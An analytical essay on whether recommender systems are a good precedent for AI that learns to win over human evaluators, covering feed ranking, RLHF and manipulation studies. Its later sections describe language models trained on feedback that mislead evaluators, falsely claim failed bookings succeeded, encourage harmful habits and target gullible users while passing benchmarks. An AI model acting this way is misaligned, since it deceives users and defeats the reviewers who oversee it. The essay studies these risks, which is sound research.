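# Recommender systems as evidence about AI that learns to win over human evaluators: where the comparison fails

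## What do recommenders and AI systems under human evaluation each optimize?

A recommender system is software that picks items from an existing stock, such as videos, posts or adverts, and ranks them for each user. Companies tune these systems largely for engagement, meaning the actions a user takes on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* and distinguish it from retention, which measures whether people choose to come back. Instagram and Twitter both moved to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, so the practice has a record of about a decade.

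Chatbots and coding assistants also learn from people's reactions. Their developers collect human judgments of a model's outputs and train it to produce outputs that people rate highly. An evaluator is a person whose task is to judge whether an AI's output is good, correct or safe to act on. One worry in AI safety is that a capable enough AI could find outputs that evaluators approve but should reject. There is little evidence about this from very capable systems, so people look for a precedent in recommenders, which have been optimized for human attention for years. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) names approval, clicks and watch time as kinds of human feedback that a system could game by manipulating the person who gives it. How good a precedent recommenders are depends on what each kind of system optimizes.

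### One feed request

X (formerly Twitter) published the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). A reader can follow a single request from start to finish using the notes X (2026) attached to a later release in May.

When a user opens the feed, the software fetches the posts she recently liked, replied to or shared, and the accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts, both recent ones from those accounts and others from the rest of the platform. To find those others, it represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and looks for the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked.

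Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes how Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for new material, narrows billions of items to thousands of candidates. A light model scores those candidates, and a heavier, more precise model then scores only the best 100.

To score the remaining items, a recommender predicts what this particular user will do with each one. X's model outputs fifteen probabilities for every post, including the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, pause on it, mute its author or report it. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) lists similarly specific predictions, such as the chance that a user will turn on a video's sound and the time she will spend on short videos after opening one. It also lists a prediction of how informative a post is, which uses a signal generated by a language model.

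The software still needs a single number per item in order to sort them, so it multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Meta's formula for Explore looks like this:

V = a·p₁ + b·p₂ − c·p₃ + …

Here V is the estimated value of an item to the user, a, b and c are weights, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the predicted chances that the user will click on the item, like it, or ask to see fewer items like it.

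Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the predictions stay the same, as an invented example shows. Post A has a 20% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance that the user taps "see less". For post B the chances are 10%, 4% and 0.2%. With weights of 1, 5 and −20, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.26, so B ranks higher. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, A scores 0.20 and B about 0.14, so A ranks higher. After scoring, the software makes some adjustments (X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly), sorts the items and shows the top of the list.

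The platform then logs what the user does, and the log becomes training data. *UniFormer* (2026) describes a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users and over 50 billion logged interactions a day, or roughly 125 per user. Engineers continually retrain the prediction models on these logs. Explore's models can update every hour. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that, for the company's recommendation models more broadly, a newly trained update took three to six hours to enter service in 2021–22 and now takes about one minute.

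"The feed optimizes engagement" is therefore shorthand. The prediction model learns to be accurate, and training doesn't directly reward it for changing what users do. The sorting step puts the highest scores first. The weights, which determine what a high score means, come from people or from tuning procedures that people set up. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) reports that engineers at one short-video platform set both the combining formula and its parameters by hand, based on how the feed performed with real users. If a recommender does come to exploit its users, the choice of weights could be one cause, even if no model learned to exploit them.

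### How platforms test a change

Platforms judge a new set of weights, or any other change, with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than the expected noise is probably an effect of the change.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 of these tests a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, but the outcomes companies care about take longer to appear. The workshop's standard case was using seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change would affect the number of daily users six months later.

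A holdout experiment is a slower test in which the platform keeps some users off a change, or a batch of changes, for a long time and then compares them with everyone else. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* reports that most product teams on Facebook's main app kept 1–5% of users away from new features for half a year, measured the combined effect, released the group and began again with a new one. Cunningham and colleagues say that team goals measured this way usually cover six to twelve months, and place them between the company's overall targets and the short tests that decide a launch. At least seven platforms also run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and one Facebook test of notifications ran for over a year.

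Two feedback loops change a recommender. In the fast one, logged user actions update its predictions within minutes or hours. In the slow one, staff compare groups of users over weeks or months and decide which version of the system to keep.

### Training on human judgments

The standard way to train a language model on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

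The preferences usually take the form of comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training fits the scores to the choices people made. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) writes the standard assumption as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

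where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

From then on, no person needs to read the answers. The language model writes new text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the starting model, as *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes. They need it because the reward signal is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and training too hard on a proxy raises the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

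Direct preference optimization, a variant of this method, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the derivation. New models are also no longer trained on human preferences alone. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that now includes reinforcement learning on tasks where the developer can verify the result. On those tasks, the model is trained to give answers that pass the check, regardless of what a human judge thinks of them.

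Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The oracle reward measures what the developers want, such as a correct program, but determining it typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at large scale. The human reward is one person's rating, usually given under time pressure. The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute, such as a reward model's score. Only the training reward directly affects the language model, so experiments are needed to find out whether the other two rise with it.

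### Evaluators in training and evaluators in use

An AI can meet human evaluators in two places. One is training, where a single reward model learns from many people's judgments. A common source of these judgments is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type their own prompts, read answers from two models and pick the better one. These visitors are ordinary users, unlike the annotators whom developers pay to judge answers under instructions. One visitor's quirks have little effect on the reward model, but a weakness that many visitors share, such as a liking for confident prose, will pass into it.

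People also evaluate AI outputs in use, as when a manager reads a report and acts on it or a programmer approves a code change. One person's judgment of one output then decides what happens, without being averaged with other judgments.

Wen and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. In one version, they used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. They hired 35 people through Upwork and gave them three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Training on pooled preferences had made the model better at winning approval from people who had not contributed to those preferences. However, the evaluators were working for a study, not in a job where approving a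 bad answer would have had consequences for them.

For a second task, programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. The researchers observed that their evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each program. To imitate these quick checks, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This crude rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

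Wen and colleagues also explain why exploiting the training reward differs from exploiting a person. Training optimizes the model directly on the reward, so the model can learn to exploit the reward's flaws closely, and may produce gibberish that any reader would reject. To fool a person, the model's tricks have to work beyond the reward it trained on. That is harder, but it does more damage when it succeeds, because the person who would have caught the bad output has approved it.

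### With or without a plan

"Optimizing against evaluators" can describe two different situations, and in one of them nobody intends to mislead the evaluators. Training rewards whatever raises the score, and misleading answers sometimes raise it, so the model comes to produce more of them. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. Recommenders can have such incentives too. For example, one that trains on the sum of a user's responses over time could gain by shifting her tastes towards whatever keeps her watching. Carroll and colleagues add that an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may have had too little data or training to learn it.

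A system can also influence its reviewer intentionally. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" only for cases where a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they say this implies nothing about minds or moral status. An AI agent that worked out which lines of a code change its reviewer was likely to skip, and put the flaw there, would fit this description, but a feed that sorts posts by predicted clicks does not obviously fit it.

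Evidence about models deliberately trained to mislead may transfer poorly to models that become misleading without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. The method had separated bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly (99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. It did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model, which had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

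Recommenders and AI systems under evaluation differ in four respects that bear on the comparison.

| | Recommender system | AI under human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Logged actions of many users, with tests on large groups | In training, a score fitted to many people's judgments; in use, one person's verdict |
| Range of outputs | Items that already exist in the stock | Any text, program or image the model can compose |
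| Delay | Clicks within seconds; effects on retention over weeks or months | A training score at once; a reviewer's verdict within minutes or longer; an undetected error may surface much later |
| Adaptation | The same users return and can change how they respond | An evaluator may meet a given kind of output once or many times, with or without word of earlier mistakes |

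## What is the recommender record supposed to show about human evaluators?

People who bring up recommenders in debates about AI are arguing from precedent, and the argument is easier to judge with its steps in view:

1. For about a decade, companies have spent heavily on finding out what gets people to respond to a screen.
2. They found ways of influencing people, and these have a certain strength.
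3. Evaluators are people too.
4. Training an AI to win evaluators' approval is a search of the same kind.
5. So the AI will find ways of influencing evaluators that are about as strong.

Given how much platforms test, few would dispute the claim about spending, and nobody denies that evaluators are people. Much of the disagreement is about how strong the influence was. Someone who believes that feeds captured a generation's attention and wrecked its politics will conclude from the five steps that evaluators are in serious danger, while someone who believes that feeds added some minutes of use and barely changed opinions will find the same steps reassuring.

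### The alarming reading

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin are co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. In their early 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma* (transcript at The Singju Post), they described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. That AI only worked out which photo or video would keep a person scrolling, yet they blamed it for addiction, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. They said the engineers intended none of this and were only maximizing engagement. Raskin called this first kind of system "curation AI" and the generative models that followed "creation AI". Harris made the comparison again on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), where he called social media a "little baby AI" and asked listeners to consider how much damage such a narrow system had done.

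Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system that maximizes clicks can show people things they already like to click on, or change the people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so such a system would learn to push users towards extremes. These algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", he writes in a passage quoted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, but they influence billions of people. He asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent one could do. According to Computing's *Social media*, he went further in his BBC Reith Lectures and claimed that the algorithms had outdone every dictator in history at changing what people take in.

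Both versions reason from a weak system with large effects to a strong system with larger ones, but they differ in how the effects come about. In Russell's account, the system changes the individual in front of it, which is also the fear about an AI and its reviewer. Harris and Raskin put much of the blame on competition. Companies race for attention, and their products become so entangled with ordinary life that people cannot leave. A teenager without Snapchat is left out, and a journalist has to be on Twitter. All of that could be true even if each user were quite hard to fool. A programmer who reviews an AI's code is not trapped on a platform because her friends are there. If Harris and Raskin are right, their account is a good reason to worry about how companies release AI, but a weaker reason to worry about evaluators.

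### Requests for evidence

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed the widely read versions of the case against recommenders and found them unconvincing. He was most critical of Harris's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that WhatsApp, a rough control group because it has no adverts or recommender, has bad outcomes anyway. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and mentioned lynchings, as though this supported his argument. Shah complains that Harris kept answering challenges to the argument with more examples of technology causing harm. Shah was also unimpressed that companies had changed their products after criticism, because public pressure would have had that effect whether or not the critics were right.

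The WhatsApp exchange shows a weakness in the alarming reading, because "social media" covers phones, group chats, public shaming and much else besides ranking. Only the ranking resembles an AI that learns from human approval, so harms with other causes are not evidence about evaluators.

Shah thought that nobody knew whether recommenders were harmful. The data he had seen did not support the worry, but he thought a plausible mechanism and a strong profit motive were reasons to investigate it. He also doubted that work on recommenders would teach people much about AI alignment, because he saw the core problem there as a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, which recommenders do not do.

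Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, challenged Russell's mechanism more specifically. He accepted that a sophisticated enough system would reshape its users but asked for evidence that existing ones do. He expected the effect to be too small to matter, because making a person more predictable is hard, and any gain from it would be lost in the noise or trivial beside the gains from showing people what they already want. He also distinguished changing users' preferences from informing them about new options, two things Russell's account conflates. A feed that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel makes her more likely to click on that channel's next video, so the system has a reason to introduce such channels. But she has only learned that the channel exists, and her preferences may not have changed.

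One reply pointed to a Facebook paper on choosing notifications with reinforcement learning, a method that can take later rewards into account, but the paper left it unclear whether a system that ignored later rewards would have done as well. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues reported that several platforms seemed to be considering such methods for long-term goals, but they still could not say whether any deployed recommender manipulates its users. They explain that evidence is scarce because companies own the systems and rarely let outsiders examine them, and because a company that published proof of manipulation would harm itself. We should therefore expect little public evidence of manipulation whether or not it is common.

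### What the experiments measured

The most reliable numbers come from experiments that removed the ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some users of Facebook and Instagram to a feed with the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 US election. The sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also cite a group of Twitter users, kept on a chronological feed since 2016, who saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper similarly concluded that ranking changes in general seldom shift satisfaction,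 well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect.

People's feeds changed much more than their opinions. The chronological feed showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from politically like-minded sources, by about a third according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. Users then saw less uncivil language, but their political attitudes stayed the same.

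These null results call for caution. Three months is short, and an election is an odd time to look for changes of mind, because people are hearing about politics from everywhere. Joshua Tucker, who worked on the Meta studies, made both points in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* and said that a two-year experiment might have come out differently. The researchers also changed only a few people's feeds and left everyone else's alone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that this design misses any effect that ranking has by changing what people post. The same paper asked users after every tweet how they felt about each political side. Tweets picked by an engagement-based algorithm left users warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than tweets from a chronological feed did, though nobody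 knows how long the feeling lasts.

A more basic problem is that removing an influence may not undo it. If a feed changed someone's mind in 2017, switching the feed off in 2020 may not change it back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both turning the algorithmic feed on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the study.

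Switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off for people who already had it changed none of the political attitudes, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists and they kept following them afterwards. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party relative to their own.

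The Meta experiments tested only the removal of ranking, so they do not show that ranking had no political effect. But Gauthier and colleagues did not find what Russell described. His mechanism should push people towards whichever extreme makes them most predictable, and polarization should have risen, but opinions moved in one political direction. Part of what lasted was a list of followed accounts, which looks more like Freitas-Groff's new YouTube channel than like changed preferences. Seven weeks may be too short for deeper changes.

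When researchers choose content for its effect on an attitude, the attitude does move. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to reorder people's X feeds as they browse, raising or lowering posts that express hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The experiment ran during the 2024 election summer with 1,256 US users, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Affective polarization changed, although it had stayed flat when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's own algorithm on and off. The two studies differ in more than their aim, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the null results depend partly on what the ranking was designed to do.

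### The reassuring reading

Kevin Munger, a political scientist, hoped the Meta experiments would end criticisms of "the algorithm" that he thinks rely on mechanisms that do not exist. He thinks people spent less time on the chronological feed because it is a worse product.

Munger was writing about feeds, but one can extend the argument to AI. Companies with billions of users and strong commercial incentives have spent years optimizing for human responses. Users' sessions grew longer and their habits stronger, but where their opinions changed at all, they changed by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some of the gains in activity reversed when companies tracked them for longer. Perhaps people are hard to steer, and an AI that looks for ways to fool its reviewers will find few.

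This version needs a stronger premise than the alarming one does. A single trick that works on people proves that such tricks exist. A search that turns up nothing proves little unless it would have found something had there been something to find. Suppose someone gives a probability p to the claim that people have weaknesses strong enough to matter for evaluators, and suppose that the platforms' search would have exposed such weaknesses with probability d. If the search came up empty, the probability should fall to

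p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If the starting probability is 50%, a failed search lowers it to about 9% when the search had a 90% chance of finding something that was there, but only to about 44% when that chance was 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show that how reassuring a failed search is depends almost entirely on that chance, d.

For opinions, d is probably low. The platforms were optimizing engagement, and engagement changed most. Effects on opinion were a by-product that few of their tests measured. Shah was similarly unsure whether engagement-based ranking polarizes people as a side effect, but he was confident that people could eventually build tools that persuade on purpose.

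It is not obvious whether the findings on engagement or the findings on beliefs apply to an evaluator. An AI in training is rewarded for approval as a feed is rewarded for engagement, so the 20% and 10% falls in time spent look like the relevant figures. But a reviewer who approves a wrong answer usually believes it is right, and the feeds hardly changed beliefs. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training a small model raised approval but hardly raised accuracy, favours the comparison with engagement. Even so, the record can only suggest whether the risk is large or small, because there is no way to convert minutes spent on Instagram into the chance that a reviewer passes a faulty program.

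### When a precedent counts

Using recommenders as the precedent also means choosing them over other possible precedents. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. To estimate how likely something is from past cases, one must decide which past cases are of the same kind, but everything belongs to many kinds. A smoker who cycles to work belongs among smokers and among cyclists, and the two groups have different death rates. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of the problem affect the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as frequency. He takes the basic notion to be the probability of one thing given another, so the question of how probable something is may have no single answer unless we specify what is given.

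An AI that seeks a reviewer's approval resembles a recommender because both are software optimized on human reactions. It also resembles a building contractor whose work has to pass inspection, and the language models that researchers have tasked with changing people's opinions. Each comparison suggests a different level of risk. Recommenders come to mind first partly because they are familiar and companies have measured them thoroughly, but neither fact makes them the closest match.

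Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), a philosophical study of analogical arguments, offers two conditions for judging whether a precedent is relevant. First, the familiar case must show a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the outcome one wants to predict. Second, there must be no critical difference, meaning that the new case doesn't lack any feature that was important to that connection.

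The alarming reading has trouble meeting the first requirement. Recommenders and AI under evaluation are both optimized on human responses. Experiments link that optimization to time spent, which fell when researchers removed the ranking. They do not link it to the collapse of democracies, and the example of WhatsApp suggests that other causes could be enough. The reassuring reading has a similar gap, because it would need optimization that targeted people's beliefs and failed, and the platforms optimized for other things. The record gives decent support to a narrower claim, that systems that optimize a human response can raise that response considerably.

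Whether the narrower claim carries over to evaluators depends on the differences between the two cases. Bartha's second requirement suggests three questions about each difference. Does the difference exist in the systems that people build and use? Does it affect exploitability, meaning how easily a system can get a person to approve something she should reject? Does it make the record understate or overstate the risk to evaluators?

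Some differences between the two cases do little to weaken the comparison. It is doubtful that AI developers are more careful than the platforms were under commercial pressure, because AI companies also compete fiercely, as Harris himself stresses. People do stay on a platform because their friends are there, and nothing similar holds a reviewer in place, but this difference affects whether a person can leave and has little to do with whether she can spot a bad answer.

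Russell's point about intelligence bears on the third question. Unlike a feed, an AI agent may be able to reason about the person who checks its work. If feeds had modest effects because they can't do this, the risk is greater than the record suggests. If the effects were modest because people's views are hard to change, more intelligence would add little, and the record would be a roughly accurate guide to the risk. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can't distinguish these explanations, because neither feed reasons about its reader.

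## Does a population average protect people in a way that a single verdict does not?

People who discount the recommender record often argue that platforms optimize for crowds. A company wants to raise the average time that millions of people spend on its app. A trick that works on a few of them and irritates everyone else lowers that average, so the company drops it. An AI whose work goes to one reviewer needs only her approval, so no crowd filters out a trick that happens to work on her. If that is right, users of recommenders had a safeguard that reviewers lack, and the record is too reassuring.

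The safeguard exists, but it covers less of a recommender than the argument assumes, and AI training has a version of it too.

### Three averages and one prediction

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things people can mean when they say a platform "maximizes" something. The first and broadest is company goals, such as daily users, revenue, or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. The second is team goals, which a platform measures against a holdout group. The third is launch tests, the A/B tests a platform uses to decide whether to release a new feature. The fourth is the ranking function, which sorts items by predictions such as pClick, the chance that a specific user clicks on a specific item.

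Company goals, holdout goals and launch tests all add up the behaviour of many people, but the ranking function mostly doesn't. An item reaches the top of someone's feed largely because of how the system predicts she will respond, even if the same item would bore everyone else. These predictions are specific to her, though some parts of the ranking are the same for all users, including the basic weights and the quality scores that platforms assign to an item regardless of who is looking at it.

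So the averages filter versions of the system, but they reveal little about how a version affects any one person. Suppose a new version makes 2% of users worse off by half a standard deviation on a well-being survey and has no effect on anyone else. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. Large platforms can easily log the clicks of that many people, but their surveys reach only a small fraction of users. If the same version also gets those 2% to spend more time on the app, average time rises, which counts in the version's favour in the launch test.

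Totals don't weigh people equally either. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the engagement, so total clicks or minutes mainly reflect the behavior of heavy users. If heavy users are also the easiest to hook, a platform that raises its total is responding mostly to the people it should worry about most.

Some platforms score an item more highly when different kinds of people engage with it, which is a stronger safeguard than an average. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study of comments from 2020, in which content with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than content with a uniform one. A trick that works on one narrow group can raise an average if the group responds strongly enough, but it does little for a score that depends on agreement between groups.

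### Pooled training in language models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that recommenders optimize for each user individually, while today's language models mostly optimize for all users collectively. In training, then, the usual contrast between recommenders and AI is the wrong way round.

The standard reward model takes no input identifying who judged an answer. Suppose 980 of 1,000 people prefer an honest answer and 20 prefer a flattering one, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of person is asking. The reward model fits one pair of scores to everyone's choices, and the flattering answer scores about 3.9 points lower. Each person's choice also counts once, however strongly they feel, so the 20 cannot outweigh the 980.

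Averaging over a population protects people against tricks that please only a minority, but not against tricks that exploit a weakness most people share, such as a liking for confident prose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The effects may differ in size with real people, but their direction is what one would expect if the average listener likes exaggeration.

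Pooling also works less well when the judges have all been listening to the same AI. Qiu and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which several people and one AI estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person takes her own noisy measurements and also gives some weight to the AI's estimate, which the AI in turn forms from what the people believe. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI's estimate contains her own earlier opinion, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where a trust of 1 means giving another's opinion as much weight as one's own. The group then fails to reach the truth whenever

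(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, the condition is met if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Very large groups don't meet it automatically, because people tend to trust a crowd's opinion less as the crowd grows. In reality, people also check facts and AI systems have other sources of information, which makes a false consensus less likely. Evidence from real chat logs is mixed, since the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after new versions of GPT came out but in some cases rose over time. Still, the model explains why a million judgments can provide much less evidence than a million independent ones.

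### A thousand users

How well a population average protects people can depend on whether the system can tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that could give a certain manipulative reply. Twenty would reward it with +1 each, and the other 980 would dislike it and give −0.1 each. An honest reply scores 0 with everyone. If the chatbot gives the manipulative reply to all 1,000, the total is 20 − 98 = −78, and training drops it. If the chatbot can identify the 20 and gives the reply only to them, the total is +20, and training reinforces it.

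The chatbot can gain from manipulation without identifying the 20 perfectly. A manipulative reply raises its expected score whenever the user has a better than 1-in-11 chance of being one of them. For a user chosen at random, the chance is 1 in 50, but a cue about five times as common among the 20 as among the rest is enough to raise it to 1 in 11. Suppose a certain way of asking for reassurance appears in messages from 15 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980. Manipulating everyone who writes that way scores 15 − 9.8 = +5.2, although most of them dislike it.

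A recommender has such cues by design, because it predicts each user's behaviour from their history. A language model trained on pooled feedback can have them too, even if nobody builds a model of each user, because it can learn to vary its answers with what the conversation contains. Pooled training therefore protects people only to the extent that the conversation doesn't reveal who they are.

### Learning from simulated users

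Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to pick people out like this. They call users "gameable" if a system can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. They use "feedback gaming" to mean winning good ratings by influencing the rater instead of doing the task well.

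The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, and had it talk to users simulated by language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both, then had the new model hold fresh conversations, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

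There were four kinds of conversation, and at first every user was gameable. In the first, the user asked the chatbot to book something and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the second, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the third, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views. In the fourth, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage users to give in to urges to drink or gamble. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters learned them too.

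Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward bad advice, so they reduced the share of these "gameable" users to as little as 2%. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user. The profiles implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in gameable users and to give the rest appropriate advice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, reports that the chatbot was manipulative 95% of the time with vulnerable users and 2% of the time with others.

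If those rates held in a population with 2% gameable users, under 4% of all replies would be manipulative, which would barely change an average over users. Williams and colleagues also found no sign of the problem on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the model they had started with.

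The researchers' method of choosing training examples probably gave a small minority of users more influence. Each round sampled 160 conversations per environment and kept the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest. With 2% of users gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would involve one. If those three got the highest ratings, they would supply nearly a third of the positive examples. Real thumbs-up buttons may work similarly, since they also record the reactions of people who felt strongly enough to press them. The model then learns from the most pleased and most displeased users, not from an average of all users.

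The profiles turned out not to matter much. Williams and colleagues ran follow-up tests in which half the users were gameable. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned that users who liked red were gameable, and it learned this faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In another version, there were no profiles and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. In the example of 1,000 users, those rates would produce a net loss, with 15 points gained and 19.6 lost. With half the users gameable, the same rates would produce a large net gain. Williams and colleagues expect that the rates would change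 with the share of gameable users.

The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, even as much as three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm, but the model's benchmark scores improved, so it looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to catch.

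### How far simulated users can be trusted

No real person gave feedback in any of these experiments, and a language model told to act as a gullible person may reward manipulation more consistently than a gullible person would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the results matter as long as some small fraction of real users gives feedback of this kind. That seems right about whether targeting is possible, but it doesn't settle how strongly real gameable users react or how reliably their messages identify them. The worked example shows that the outcome depends on both.

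They also regard Wen and colleagues' experiment with real evaluators as a conservative estimate of what would happen with users, because a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer. It can't exploit her particular weaknesses and has to find tricks that work across annotators. An annotator who chats with the model loses some of this protection, since her messages reveal something about her. The argument is plausible, but the experiment shows only that a trick can work on people in general, not that a model can identify the real people it works on.

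In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later used a variant of the same simulation to train 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same kinds of conversation, with half the users gameable. Their training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, so other users' dislike never counts directly against an answer that pleases the current user. Even so, the model could earn good ratings harmlessly, for instance by asking the user questions.

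Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and measured exploitation) but more when giving advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to the set-up. The therapy prompt cast the chatbot as a therapist and described the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded to both with caution. In the advice conversations, the clue was the user's validation-seeking tone, which larger models were better at detecting and using. A reviewer at work is more likely to reveal her weaknesses through tone and habit than through an explicit label, so the advice result seems closer to that case. The models are small by current standards, and the simulated ratings agreed poorly with those of a second language model, which Eshuijs and colleagues attributed to the task being subjective.

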